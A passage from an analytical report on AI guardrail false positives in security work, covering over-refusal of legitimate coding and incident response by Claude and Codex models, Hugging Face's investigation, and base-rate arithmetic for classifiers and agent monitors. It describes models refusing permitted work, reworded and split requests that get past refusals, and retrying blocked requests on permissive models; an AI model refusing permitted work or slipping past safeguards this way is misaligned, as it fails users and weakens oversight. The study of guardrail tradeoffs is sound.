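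The complaints probably began earlier than Vaughan's dates imply. The February thread on Hacker News links to issue #11561, and the tracker numbers issues in order, so #12171 most likely dates from February too. Vaughan infers from the complaints that the classifier reacts to words such as "token", "HMAC" (a method of signing messages) and "payload", and that it becomes more likely to flag requests as a session goes on. This inference is plausible but rests on users' guesses about what triggered the classifier.

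The best-known Codex episode involved a different guardrail, Guardian, a model inside Codex that automatically reviews the agent's proposed actions by following written instructions. OpenAI changed those instructions in version 0.144.0, released on 9 July. According to Vaughan, Guardian then treated ordinary `git push` commands, which upload a developer's changes to a shared repository, as attempts to steal data, and also flagged scripts that replace old credentials and the publishing of software packages. OpenAI withdrew the change four days later, in version 0.144.2.

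The rollback is well supported, since Vaughan quotes OpenAI's changelog on "rolling back a prompting regression". The changelog entry doesn't mention git pushes, so that detail depends on Vaughan alone. It is believable because a push sends data off the machine and the command rarely shows who owns the destination. Replaying a few hundred stored harmless commands before the release would probably have caught a failure this large, even if, as Vaughan argues, no set of tests can guarantee that new instructions are better in every case.

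Fable 5 returned to the market on 1 July with a classifier that, Anthropic disclosed, flags routine coding and debugging more often. Anthropic gave no figure, but its admission is stronger evidence than any forum post because the company can measure its own classifier and has little reason to exaggerate its mistakes. Anthropic classes debugging as benign, so these blocks were errors under its own policy, and it expected them when it released the classifier.

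### Reading a count of complaints

The only count of complaints about Claude Code comes at second hand. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*, which summarizes an article in The Register, puts the number of GitHub reports about usage policy errors on seemingly benign content at over 30 in April 2026. It describes a dramatic rise since October 2025. A count like this depends on three quantities:

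reports = harmless requests × FPR × share of blocks that users report

Thirty reports would correspond to about 300 false positives if users file an issue for one in ten, or 30,000 if they file one for every thousand. Calculating the false positive rate also requires the number of harmless requests. The rise in reports since October could come from a stricter classifier, more users, or users who had read other people's complaints and knew where to post.

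A burst of reports within days of a release, as happened on Cursor's forum after Opus 4.7, suggests that the release changed something, because the number of users seldom grows that fast. The burst doesn't show how large the change was.

### Security research and teaching

In early April, exploit developers and vulnerability analysts found that Claude Code had begun blocking work it had accepted days before. PiunikaWeb, a technology news site, reported that the researcher Tim Becker tried to resume several exploit development sessions and got the same error every time. If anything earlier in the conversation had triggered the guardrail, even a simple follow-up message could fail, and researchers had to restart the session from scratch.

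Anthropic probably intended most of these blocks, since its help page for these safeguards lists exploit development as high-risk dual use. Becker objects to the policy, arguing that serious attackers run their own models anyway and wouldn't waste a previously unknown exploit by typing it into Anthropic's service. The follow-up messages are more ambiguous. Blocking a harmless follow-up is an error if each request is judged separately, but a vendor that judges whole sessions would call it correct because the answer might continue the exploit.

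Teachers and students had a stronger case that the guardrail was wrong. SC Media lists cybersecurity lab material among the content that Opus 4.7 flagged, along with computational biology and prompts in Russian. Lab exercises can include working exploits, so some of these blocks may also have been intended, but a prompt's language doesn't affect whether it is harmful. The list also includes users whose approved exemptions didn't work when they used the model through Anthropic's API. That sounds like a fault in how Anthropic handled permissions, which retraining a classifier wouldn't fix.

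The first complaints about Fable 5 cover only the days between its release on 9 June and 12 June, when Anthropic suspended it after the US government placed it under export controls. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Karpathy had joined Anthropic a month before and otherwise praised the model, so he had no obvious motive to overstate the problem.

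Most of the anger that Goldman describes was about a guardrail that users couldn't see. Anthropic had set Fable 5 to give weaker help with building advanced AI models, without telling the user. Critics learned of this from a paragraph in a 319-page document. After a day of protest, Anthropic apologized and promised to make the restriction visible. Users can't complain about an intervention they don't notice, so public complaints will underrepresent guardrails that silently weaken or reroute answers.

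In November, the complaints turned to reverse engineering. Tom's Hardware reported on 2 November, in *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning*, that Claude Opus 5.5 was blocking it. Addy Osmani of Anthropic had confirmed adding two sentences to Claude Code's prompt to steer the model away from recreating other people's games. Osmani gave intellectual property as the reason and didn't mention security. If those sentences also blocked reverse engineering of other programs, a malware analyst could easily have blamed the cyber classifier for a refusal that the copyright rule caused.

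A single complaint can be hard to classify, as a developer's post from 19 November shows. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), the developer describes asking Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in a product they help build. Claude Code found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, but then a guardrail stopped the work. The developer finished the job with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model hosted in the EU, which proved that the flaw existed, fixed it and checked the fix.

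Anthropic lets all users look for vulnerabilities in their own source code and patch known issues, so if the guardrail fired on the one-line fix, it was a false positive. But the author also wants to know whether published attack code would work against the product, and a request to adapt such code is close to exploit development, which Anthropic intends to block. The post doesn't include the prompt, so the block could have been either a mistake or intended.

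### Hugging Face's investigation

From 9 to 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was running in an internal test of hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three days later, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described how the company had tried to investigate the attack. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events and wanted to use AI agents to reconstruct the timeline, extract traces that could identify the intruder elsewhere, and list the credentials the attack had touched.

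Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models. This required sending them large volumes of real attack commands, exploit payloads and records of how the attacker had controlled the compromised machines. The providers' guardrails blocked these requests. The team then ran the analysis on its own servers with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. This also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials in it, inside Hugging Face.

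In a longer report on 27 July, Hugging Face named the commercial models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). This is a weaker claim than the first account, in which the commercial models "did not work". Hugging Face hasn't published the prompts or said how many requests failed. GLM-5.2 deciphered most of the attacker's payloads, which the agents had split into pieces and encrypted, according to a passage from the report that Schneier (2026) reproduces in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*.

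These refusals contrast with the log investigations that Kassianik and colleagues ran, where Fable 5 had refusals in only 5 of 93 runs. The material probably explains much of the difference. An agent that searches a log with Splunk sees selected lines, while Hugging Face submitted the attack code itself in bulk. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the incident, writes on the website of SANS, a security training organization, that even the response team couldn't distinguish leftover test code from real rootkits (programs that hide an intruder's presence), so it rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure.

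A classifier that flagged this material therefore identified it correctly, but could not determine why Hugging Face was submitting it. Anthropic's July categories count incident response as benign, so most of the refusals on Fable 5 were probably errors even by the company's standard. Better decoding wouldn't have prevented them, and might have made the payloads look more harmful.

Nobody has published a figure for the time lost to the refusals. In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026) wrote that switching to another model delayed Hugging Face's response, but didn't say by how much. Hugging Face wrote on Thursday, 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week" and had already run its analysis with GLM-5.2, so the delay can't have been much more than three days. It also said that AI had let it do in hours what would usually take days, so the delay was probably a matter of hours.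 An intruder with stolen credentials can still do a lot of damage in that time.

Hugging Face added that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised other defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own servers before an incident. Lee gives the same advice and warns that a procedure for requesting exceptions cannot replace a model the team has already tried. Diana Kelley, security chief at Noma Security, argues in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* that the real problem is the lack of a verified path for incident responders. OpenAI and Anthropic both had schemes for vetting security professionals by then, but neither helps a company that applies only once it is under attack.

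### How many complaints involve encoded data

Eleven of these 12 reports have no stated link to encoded data. Vaughan cites eight Codex issues, and none of their titles mentions base64, hex, hashes, firmware or binaries. One of four threads about Opus 4.7 on Cursor's forum concerns an encoding. The descriptions are short, though, so they can't rule out an encoded string somewhere in the session.

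The exception is *Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) Usage Policy Violations*. Its author had discovered that another model had saved files as UTF-16, although the project's rules allowed only UTF-8. UTF-8 stores an English letter in one byte, while UTF-16 uses two, one of which is zero. Opus 4.7 found over 160 files in the wrong encoding and marked them as critical to fix. When it began to convert them, the guardrail stopped it for violating Anthropic's usage policy.

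The encoding could be the cause. PowerShell, the Windows command language, accepts commands as base64 made from UTF-16 text, and attackers often use this, so much of the UTF-16 in a classifier's training data may have come from malicious scripts. But Opus 4.7 had successfully worked on the same project for hours, and other users were reporting blocks on trivial edits at about the same time. The post doesn't describe the simple test of submitting one of the files in both encodings with the same request.

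Two other cases come close to showing that encoded data itself triggered a guardrail. Vaughan suspects that words in a developer's request, including "token" and "HMAC", set off the classifier, but the complaints don't say that an actual token or signature did. The payloads at Hugging Face were encrypted, but they were part of a real attack and were mixed with plain commands that a guardrail could read directly.

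The small number of reports that mention encoding is weak evidence that it rarely causes false positives. Users describe the job they were doing, and someone blocked while investigating a log may not think to mention the eight odd characters at the end of a line. The complaints are also mainly about misuse classifiers and refusals. In tests, prompt-injection detectors react strongly to the form of tool outputs, but when one drops a record from an agent's input, the user may see only an unfinished task and report it as a bug in the agent.

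### Moving to other models

By September, companies that build security products on commercial models were changing their designs. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) describes systems that send a request to a second model if the first refuses it. The Agentic SOC Alliance, which 15 security vendors founded in July, has proposed a standard design for the AI systems of a security operations center (SOC), the team that monitors a company's networks. The design keeps the center's data and rules separate from the AI model, so an operator can replace the model without rebuilding the rest.

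In a lab exercise, engineers at ExtraHop, a company that sells threat detection, asked AI agents to investigate whether someone had exploited a known flaw in the Windows software that looks up internet addresses. Many models refused when the request named the flaw by its public catalog number and asked about signs of active exploitation. The engineers then described the same investigation as network behavior, with a server making connections it should not have been making, and broke the task into steps. Most models completed that version, but one major model refused every version.

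This is closer to a controlled comparison than most field reports, because the goal stayed the same. But ExtraHop changed the wording and structure of the task at the same time, so we don't know which change mattered. The result should also worry model vendors, because if a neutral description is enough to get an investigation through, an attacker may be able to disguise a request the same way.

An operator that uses several models has to test each one, and sensitive logs may pass through more companies. Automatically retrying blocked requests on another vendor's model also weakens the guardrails for everyone who uses the product, because a request that one vendor rightly blocks will go to whichever vendor is most permissive. That may be acceptable in a product sold only to vetted security teams, but it would undo much of the protection in one open to the public.

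TechTarget also cites tests by Palo Alto Networks in which no single model found more than 40% of the vulnerabilities and the major models' findings overlapped surprisingly little. A vendor might therefore reasonably have adopted several models even if none had refused a request.

### The "safety penalty"

Bianco makes the most developed argument against strict guardrails in security work. He writes for Talos, Cisco's threat research group, and Cisco sells security products and incident response services. He uses "safety penalty" for the friction when guardrails meant to protect the general public hinder legitimate security work. Most security teams can't build or run the most capable models themselves, so they depend on a handful of providers. Each time a model refuses, an analyst has to go back to doing the work by hand, and during an attack she can't recover the lost time.

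Like Campbell and colleagues, Bianco argues that attackers face no such penalty, and adds that they can even remove the safety training from a model that has it. In his view, commercial models' guardrails were worth accepting until a few months before he wrote, because those models were much better than open-weight ones at reasoning and coding. Since then, open-weight models have closed most of the gap, while the newest commercial models have become stricter. He concludes that defenders increasingly accept restrictions without getting better capabilities in return.

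Blocked defenders lose little by switching to an open-weight model if it is nearly as good as the commercial ones. If the commercial models are still much better, a block hurts defenders more, but it also holds attackers back more. Bianco mentions that state-sponsored groups banned by providers moved to self-hosted models, which he takes as a sign of the imbalance between attackers and defenders. But the bans also pushed those groups off the strongest models, at least for a time.

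The Hugging Face case only partly fits his argument. A defender lost time to guardrails, but the case isn't an example of an attacker picking an unrestricted model to avoid them, because the attacking agents were OpenAI's own and OpenAI had reduced their refusals for the test.

Bianco's most convincing argument is for preparation. Hugging Face could switch models during an incident because running open-weight models is its business, and he points out that most organizations lack that expertise. Using a hosted copy, as the developer who turned to GLM 5.3 did, takes far less skill, but a company under attack may not want to send its logs to another provider.

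Several of the organizations giving this advice stand to profit from it, though that doesn't make the advice wrong. Cisco and the members of the Agentic SOC Alliance sell the kind of systems they recommend. Hugging Face benefits when companies adopt open-weight models, and four days after its disclosure it published a guide to hosting one, *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026), which urges every enterprise security team to act "right now". Bianco also recommends that organizations monitor how often their models refuse, which takes little effort and would show the share of requests refused, a figure that public complaints can't provide.

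### Why vendors accept these blocks

Anthropic says it is strict because of what the underlying model can do. According to the company, Mythos 5, which shares that model with Fable 5, finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts, which makes it uniquely attractive to criminals. Anthropic also says that making any model completely resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible, so the safety margin is meant to make successful jailbreaks slow and expensive.

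Dianne Na Penn, who leads product management for Anthropic's research, told Goldman that the company wanted to make Fable 5 generally available as soon as it safely could, and would keep improving the safeguards after launch. On this view, the realistic alternative to releasing an overcautious model in June was releasing it later or not at all. Developers who never work on security benefit from the earlier release, but incident responders may get a model that fails when they most need it.

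Caution is most justified where a commercial model can do something harmful that open-weight models can't. It is less justified for decoding a script or explaining a known exploit, which GLM-5.2 evidently did well enough for Hugging Face. Vendors could in principle block only the harmful tasks that open-weight models can't do, but they would need a classifier that can identify those tasks, and they would have to change what they block with each new open-weight release.

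Vendors also have their own reasons to prefer false positives to missed attacks. The US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 after learning of the Amazon researchers' bypass. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone for 19 days. Overblocking has done Anthropic less harm, bringing angry posts and some lost business. A company that has experienced both will tend to block too much, even if its users' combined losses are larger than its own.

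## Calculating the cost of false positives from base rates

Whether a vendor blocks too much depends on how many harmless requests its guardrail stops for each attack it stops, and on how much harm each kind of error does. That ratio depends on the guardrail's false positive rate, its recall and the base rate of attacks. Vendors sometimes publish a false positive rate or a recall, but the base rate is mostly a guess, and a different guess can change the ratio a hundredfold.

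### Precision when attacks are rare

Suppose a guardrail screens *N* requests. At a base rate of π, π*N* of them are harmful, and a guardrail with recall *R* flags *R*π*N* of those. It also flags *F*(1 − π)*N* of the harmless ones, where *F* is the FPR. Precision is the harmful share of everything flagged, and *N* cancels out:

precision = π*R* / (π*R* + (1 − π)*F*)

If 100 of one million requests are harmful, a guardrail with a recall of 95% catches 95 attacks. With an FPR of 1%, it also blocks 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless requests, so fewer than 1% of its blocks are correct. Lowering the FPR to 0.1% reduces the wrong blocks to about 1,000 and raises precision to 8.7%. For half of the blocks to be correct, the FPR would have to fall to about π*R*, or one harmless request in 10,500. Better recall hardly helps, because even if the guardrail caught all 100 attacks, an FPR of 1% would keep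 precision just under 1%.

| Base rate | Precision at FPR 1% | Precision at FPR 0.1% | Precision at FPR 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 91% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% | 49% | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.94% | 8.7% | 49% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.095% | 0.94% | 8.7% |

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* made this argument about intrusion detection software in 2000. His example is a small office whose computers write a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, give a base rate of 2 in 100,000 records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. With a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real.

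Axelsson expected the office's security officer to start ignoring all alarms well before that point. He had to rely on studies of power stations and other industrial plants, because nobody had tested how many false alarms a security officer will tolerate. A guardrail that blocks automatically doesn't need anyone to respond to its alarms, but each false alarm blocks a user's legitimate request. If people have to review the flags, too many false alarms can lead them to ignore the flags, as Axelsson expected of the officer.

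Test sets that contain many attacks hide the effect of low base rates. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) examines eleven evaluations of detectors that search an agent's record of tool calls for signs of a takeover. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. One detector trained for the paper flags 77% of attacked sessions and 19% of harmless ones. In the paper's test set, where half the sessions are attacks, about 80% of the detector's alerts are correct. That share drops to 7.6%, or 12 false alerts for each true one, at an attack rate of 2%, and to 0.4% at an attack rate of 0.1%.

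Precision measured on one kind of data may not hold on another, even at the same attack rate. Abbasi and colleagues also ran AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the underlying model. It caught nearly the same share of attacks on AgentDojo as on AgentDrift, a set of synthetic agent sessions, but it flagged 3.8% of harmless sessions on AgentDojo and 31.3% on AgentDrift. At an attack rate of 2%, its precision would therefore be 32% on AgentDojo and 5.4% on AgentDrift.

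### What is known about the share of harmful traffic

No AI company appears to publish the share of its traffic that is harmful. Anthropic has published counts of attackers. In a study of attackers' methods, it analyzed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The study included only accounts with enough detail to analyze, and calculating a base rate would also require the total number of accounts and an estimate of the attackers Anthropic missed. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, but presents them as case studies.

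The most useful public number is a flag rate. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, ran Anthropic's classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the month of December 2025. The classifiers flagged 0.05% of queries. A flag rate *f* mixes right and wrong flags:

*f* = π*R* + (1 − π)*F*

Since the number of false positives can't be negative, the share of queries that are harmful, π, can be at most the flag rate divided by the recall, *f*/*R*. With a recall of 95%, no more than 0.053% of queries were harmful, and with a recall of 50%, no more than 0.1%. The FPR can't be much above 0.05%. The flag rate doesn't determine the precision, because it would be the same whether all the flagged queries were harmful or none were. These limits apply only to weapons queries. Cybersecurity requests are probably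 more common, and they look far more like ordinary work.

A company could estimate its base rate by having people read a random sample of traffic, but if 1 in 10,000 requests is harmful, they would have to read about a million to find 100 harmful ones. They could read fewer if the company sampled requests with high scores more heavily and corrected for that afterwards. Even then, the readers would have to guess at intent, and an analyst's question about a malware sample may be identical to an attacker's.

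Researchers assume a base rate for attacks. Abbasi and colleagues used rates of 1% to 10% for most of their results, though they called the real share of hijacked sessions small and unknown. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) assumes that 1% of tool outputs carry an attack. At that rate, a detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% and a recall of 95% would be correct in 91% of its flags. If the real figure were 0.01%, it would be correct in 8.7%.

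### How an average hides a group

An overall FPR is an average of the rates for different groups, weighted by how many harmless requests each group sends. Suppose a vendor truthfully reports 0.5%. If everyone sends the same number of requests, the rate could be 0.1% for 95% of users and 8.1% for the 5% who do technical work:

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 8.1% = 0.5%

The technical users then get 81% of the false positives. A technical user who sends 50 requests a day is wrongly blocked about four times a day, while any other user who sends as many is wrongly blocked once every 20 days.

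The overall FPR, *F*, limits the FPR of any one group, but only loosely if the group is small. A group that sends a share *w* of the harmless requests can't have an FPR above *F*/*w*. An overall FPR of 0.5% therefore allows an FPR of up to 10% for a group that sends 5% of the harmless requests, and up to 50% for one that sends 1%.

Two AI developers have measured gaps of about this size. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026), from Google DeepMind, compared ways to detect cyber misuse. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein et al., 2026), from Reflection AI, tested a probe on 3,217 harmless coding sessions and 750 harmless security requests.

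| Guardrail | Flagged in harmless coding | Flagged among harmless security requests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 0.3% of prompts | 14.09% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as classifier | 0.2% of prompts | 6.71% |
| Google DeepMind's selected probe | 0.7% of prompts | 6.71% |
| Reflection AI's probe | 0.56% of sessions | 5.73% |

The figures in the last row use different units. A long session offers many chances for a false flag, so the gap would be wider if both figures were counted per request. On the other hand, both sets of security requests are deliberately hard. Google DeepMind's experts chose requests that superficially resemble attacks, such as a question about how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. A real security team would also send easier ones.

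Suppose 5% of a product's harmless requests resembled the security set and the rest resembled the coding set. At these rates, Gemini 2.5 Flash would have an overall FPR of about 1%, and 71% of its false positives would be security requests.

The gap can be even larger for harmless text that closely matches an attack. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, a standard probe scored almost perfectly in the usual test but flagged a median of 80% of the harmless counterparts of attacks and 98% of look-alikes. Training on matched harmless examples cut those rates to 17% and 11% for applications seen in training.

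Precision also depends on the mix of harmless sessions. At an attack rate of 2%, the detector that Abbasi and colleagues trained has a precision of 11.7% if all the harmless sessions are ordinary, and 3.9% if they are all hard cases. An operator who reports a precision should state which harmless sessions were used to calculate it.

A higher FPR for technical users doesn't necessarily mean lower precision for them, because their group may also contain more attackers. Suppose a million requests include 100 harmful ones, 90 of them come from the 5% of traffic that is technical, and recall is 95% for both groups. The guardrail's precision is then about 2.1% on technical traffic, where the FPR is 8.1%, and 1.0% on the rest, where the FPR is 0.1%. A vendor that compares only precision would conclude that its guardrail treats technical users slightly better, even though their harmless requests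 are 81 times as likely to be blocked. The higher precision supports stricter screening of security work, but the FPR shows which users that screening wrongly blocks most often.

### Errors over a long task

If a guardrail checks every step of an agent's task and wrongly flags a harmless step with probability *p*, the chance that *n* steps all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, provided the errors are independent. The chance of at least one wrong flag is

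1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a guardrail wrongly flags 1% of benign steps, a 50-step task has about a 39% chance of at least one false positive, assuming the errors are independent. To keep that chance at 5%, the operator would need a false positive rate of about 0.1% per step.

Measured rates are usually lower than this formula predicts. Based on the average number of outputs per task, it predicts that Prompt Guard 1 would stop about 74% of AgentDojo tasks, but Liu measured 54%. For ProtectAI v2 on τ-bench, it predicts 92%, but the measured rate was 80%.

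Part of the difference comes from using an average length. If half the tasks had one output and half had six, the average would be 3.5. Independent errors at a rate of 30% per output would stop 59% of these tasks, but the formula gives 71% for the average length. Unequal lengths can't explain the whole difference, because ProtectAI v2 stops nearly as many of the same AgentDojo tasks as the formula predicts.

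False positives are also correlated within tasks. A detector that reacts to one field name will flag every record that contains it, and an agent that reads one such record often reads several more in the same task. The first flag stops the task, so later flags have no further effect. If the per-step false positive rate *p* is 1% and each task has 50 steps, false positives would stop only 1% of tasks if every step in those tasks were flagged, but 50% if no task had more than one flag.

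Correlation lowers the overall rate by concentrating the errors on fewer tasks. Suppose 10% of an agent's tasks involve malware and have a *p* of 9.1%, while the others have a *p* of 0.1%. The average is still 1%. Over 50 steps, the guardrail stops about 14% of all tasks, compared with 39% if every task had a *p* of 1%. But it stops 99% of the malware tasks, so an analyst who does only those would find the agent useless.

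Correlated errors also weaken repeated flags as evidence against a user. Suppose one user in 10,000 is an attacker, and each check has a recall of 95% and an FPR of 1%. After one flag, the chance that the user is an attacker is about 0.9%. After two independent flags it is about 47%, which might justify a closer look at the account. But if an analyst submits the same log twice and gets two flags, the second adds almost no evidence. A system that treats the two flags as independent would put the chance that she is an attacker at 47%, when it is still close to 0.9%.

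An operator can avoid much of this by setting the threshold on whole sessions. Alfano and colleagues did so because a single false flag can interrupt a harmless session. They aimed to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a difficult validation set. The same threshold flagged 0.56% of the ordinary coding sessions, some of which ran to a million tokens.

### When blocking is worth its cost

A guardrail with a precision of 1% can still be worth running. Let *h* be the probability that a request is harmful, given everything the guardrail knows about it. Let *C* be the cost of blocking a harmless request and *L* the loss from letting a harmful one through. Blocking has an expected cost of (1 − *h*)*C*, and allowing the request has an expected cost of *hL*. Blocking is cheaper when *hL* > (1 − *h*)*C*, which rearranges to

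*h* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

If a wrong block costs $5 (five minutes of an engineer's time at $60 an hour) and a missed attack costs $50,000, blocking a request makes sense when the probability that it is an attack is at least about 0.01%. At that threshold, 9,999 of 10,000 similar requests are harmless.

A safety margin can make economic sense even when more than 99% of blocks are wrong. In the example with a million requests and a false positive rate of 1%, the 9,999 wrong blocks cost users about $50,000, while the 95 correct ones prevent $4.75 million in losses, or 95 times as much.

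With the same inputs, the base rate of 0.01% is almost exactly the threshold, so even a request with no evidence either way is borderline. Blocking all one million requests would cost users $4,999,500 and prevent $5 million in losses. A working classifier avoids this outcome because it rates most requests as safer than average, so they can pass. Still, a company that would never consider shutting down its product on these grounds probably doesn't believe all three inputs.

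The *h* in this rule is seldom the score that a classifier reports. Many detectors are trained on roughly equal numbers of attacks and harmless items. If a detector's scores are accurate probabilities for that mix, then in traffic with one attack per 10,000 requests, a score of 0.5 corresponds to an *h* of 0.01%, and a score of 0.99 to about 1%. About 99 in 100 requests that score 0.99 would therefore be harmless, though an operator might read that score as near certainty of an attack.

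For a threshold that is already in use, the practical choice is whether to move it. Lowering it raises recall by some amount Δ*R* and the FPR by Δ*F*, and this pays for itself when

π/(1 − π) × Δ*R*/Δ*F* > *C*/*L*

Alfano and colleagues tested their probe on single security requests at two thresholds. The lower threshold raised recall from 67.6% to 78.7% and the FPR from 2.00% to 5.73%, so Δ*R*/Δ*F* is about 3. With a *C* of $5 and an *L* of $50,000, the lower threshold is worthwhile if more than about one security request in 30,000 is harmful. That condition is easy to meet, so on these figures a cautious vendor has a good case for the lower threshold.

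### How far the threshold moves

The case for caution depends heavily on *L*, the loss that a block prevents. An attacker who is refused may get the same help from another model. If 99% of the harm would happen anyway, an attack that does $50,000 of damage has an *L* of $500. The lower threshold in the probe example would then be worth using only if at least one security request in 300 were harmful.

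Anthropic uses similar reasoning in its proposed scale for rating jailbreaks. A jailbreak rates low on capability gain, one of the scale's four criteria, if weaker models or other widely available tools can already do the same thing. By that standard, the demonstration in the Amazon case had an *L* close to zero. A new exploit that only the strongest models can write would have a much higher *L*.

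*C* varies just as much. During a live incident, a wrong block may leave an intruder inside the network longer and could cost thousands of dollars. This table uses invented values to show how far the threshold can move.

| Situation | *C* | *L* | Block when *h* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine work, attacker has no alternative | $5 | $50,000 | 0.01% |
| Routine work, 99% of the harm would happen anyway | $5 | $500 | 1% |
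| Live incident, attacker has no alternative | $5,000 | $50,000 | 9% |
| Live incident, 99% of the harm would happen anyway | $5,000 | $500 | 91% |

A guardrail usually can't distinguish a live incident from routine work, so one threshold has to cover both. If one wrong block in 1,000 costs $5,000 and the others cost $5, the average *C* is about $10, and the threshold rises only from 0.01% to 0.02%. Rare emergencies are therefore a weak reason to loosen guardrails for everyone, and a much better reason to identify the people who handle emergencies and treat them separately.

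*L* is harder to estimate than *C*. Most harmful requests probably lead to no damage, but a few could contribute to an attack that costs many millions of dollars, so the average depends on events too rare to measure. If a vendor knows only that *L* is between $500 and $5 million, a *C* of $5 gives thresholds from 1% down to 0.0001%. The rule can't settle a disagreement that wide, but it shows what a vendor is assuming. A vendor that blocks at an *h* of 0.01% is treating one missed attack as equal to about 10,000 wrong blocks.

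Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind scored their classifiers with weights of this kind, giving 50 to the FPR on ordinary prompts, 5 to the share of attacks missed and 2 to the FPR on harmless security requests. They wrote that flagging security requests occasionally "is acceptable". The weights apply to rates, and a one-point rise in the FPR on ordinary prompts affects many more people than the same rise on security requests. If ordinary prompts outnumber harmless security requests by 25 to 1, each wrong block adds the same amount to the score, even though one weight is 25 times the other.

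By the same conversion, if there were 10,000 ordinary prompts for every attack, weights of 50 and 5 would make one missed attack equal to 1,000 wrong blocks, which gives a threshold of about 0.1%. Kramár and colleagues didn't derive their weights this way, so these figures only indicate the scale. The weight of 2 had less influence than it seems, because they set the thresholds on validation data that contained no harmless security requests.

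A guardrail could log a borderline request and act only if more evidence follows, instead of blocking or allowing it immediately. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes similar "waiting-time policies" for computer networks, because acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring them all makes the system useless. Waiting suits harm that builds up over many requests better than harm that a single answer can cause.

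### The costs to count

An estimate of *C* should include at least five kinds of cost. Few of them have measured values.

| Cost | What to count | What has been measured |
|---|---|---|
| Lost time | rewording the request, waiting, or doing the work by hand | no published average; probably hours for Hugging Face |
| Lost context | work that an agent has to repeat after a block | about 247,000 tokens used before the average refusal by Claude Opus 4.8, in the tests by Saebo and colleagues |
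| Weaker answers | mistakes by the fallback model that the requested model would have avoided | no published figure for blocked requests |
| Abandoned security fixes | flaws left open because the user gave up | no published count |
| Reviewer hours | checking flags and handling complaints | 58 to 203 alerts per 1,000 sessions for two detectors tested by Abbasi and colleagues |

A *C* of $5 assumes the user loses five minutes, which fits someone who rewords a question and gets an answer. If a block ends a long session that takes the user an hour to rebuild, *C* is $60 and the threshold rises from 0.01% to 0.12%. A guardrail that stops agents late in their work should therefore use a higher threshold than one that screens the first message, unless the later steps are also more dangerous.

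Abandoned fixes may be the most important omission, because a flaw that stays open can lead to the kind of attack the guardrail is meant to prevent. If one wrong block in 10,000 leaves a flaw that an intruder later exploits at a cost of $50,000, the average *C* rises from $5 to $10. Nobody knows whether the real rate is one in 10,000 or one in ten million. The rate is probably highest for requests to find or patch vulnerabilities, which cautious guardrails block most often.

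Reviewer hours are easier to calculate. If 2% of sessions are attacked and each alert takes ten minutes to review, reviewers using the detector that produces 203 alerts per 1,000 sessions would spend about 34 hours to find 15 of the 20 hijacked sessions. A better detector from the same study produces 58 alerts, which take under ten hours to review, and finds about 14. The first detector requires about 24 more hours of review to find one or two more hijacked sessions. That could be worthwhile for an agent that moves money, if reviewers can stay attentive through about 200 alerts.

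Operators can measure some of the missing values. To measure lost time, they can compare how long users take to finish a task after a wrong block with how long similar uninterrupted tasks take. To measure how much weaker the answers are, they can run a sample of harmless flagged requests through both the requested model and the fallback, and have someone grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Users who leave after a block won't appear in the completion times, so operators should count them separately.

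## Verifying users and giving them different limits

An incident responder and an intruder can send a guardrail the same script, so the request alone may not show which one sent it. A vendor can instead check who its users are beforehand and block fewer requests from those it has vetted. By autumn 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all ran such verification programs for security work.

### Why vetting justifies fewer blocks

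Whether blocking a request is justified depends on how likely the request is to be harmful, which depends on both its content and the base rate of harmful requests in the user's group. Vetting lowers that base rate, so the same request is less likely to be harmful when it comes from a vetted user.

Suppose unvetted and vetted users each send a million security requests. One in 1,000 requests from unvetted users is harmful, compared with one in 100,000 from vetted users. A wrong block costs $5 and a missed attack costs $5,000. These base rates and costs are invented. Both groups' requests go through the probe that Alfano and colleagues tested, set to the higher of its two thresholds, where it flags 67.6% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones.

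| | Unvetted group | Vetted group |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 1,000 | 10 |
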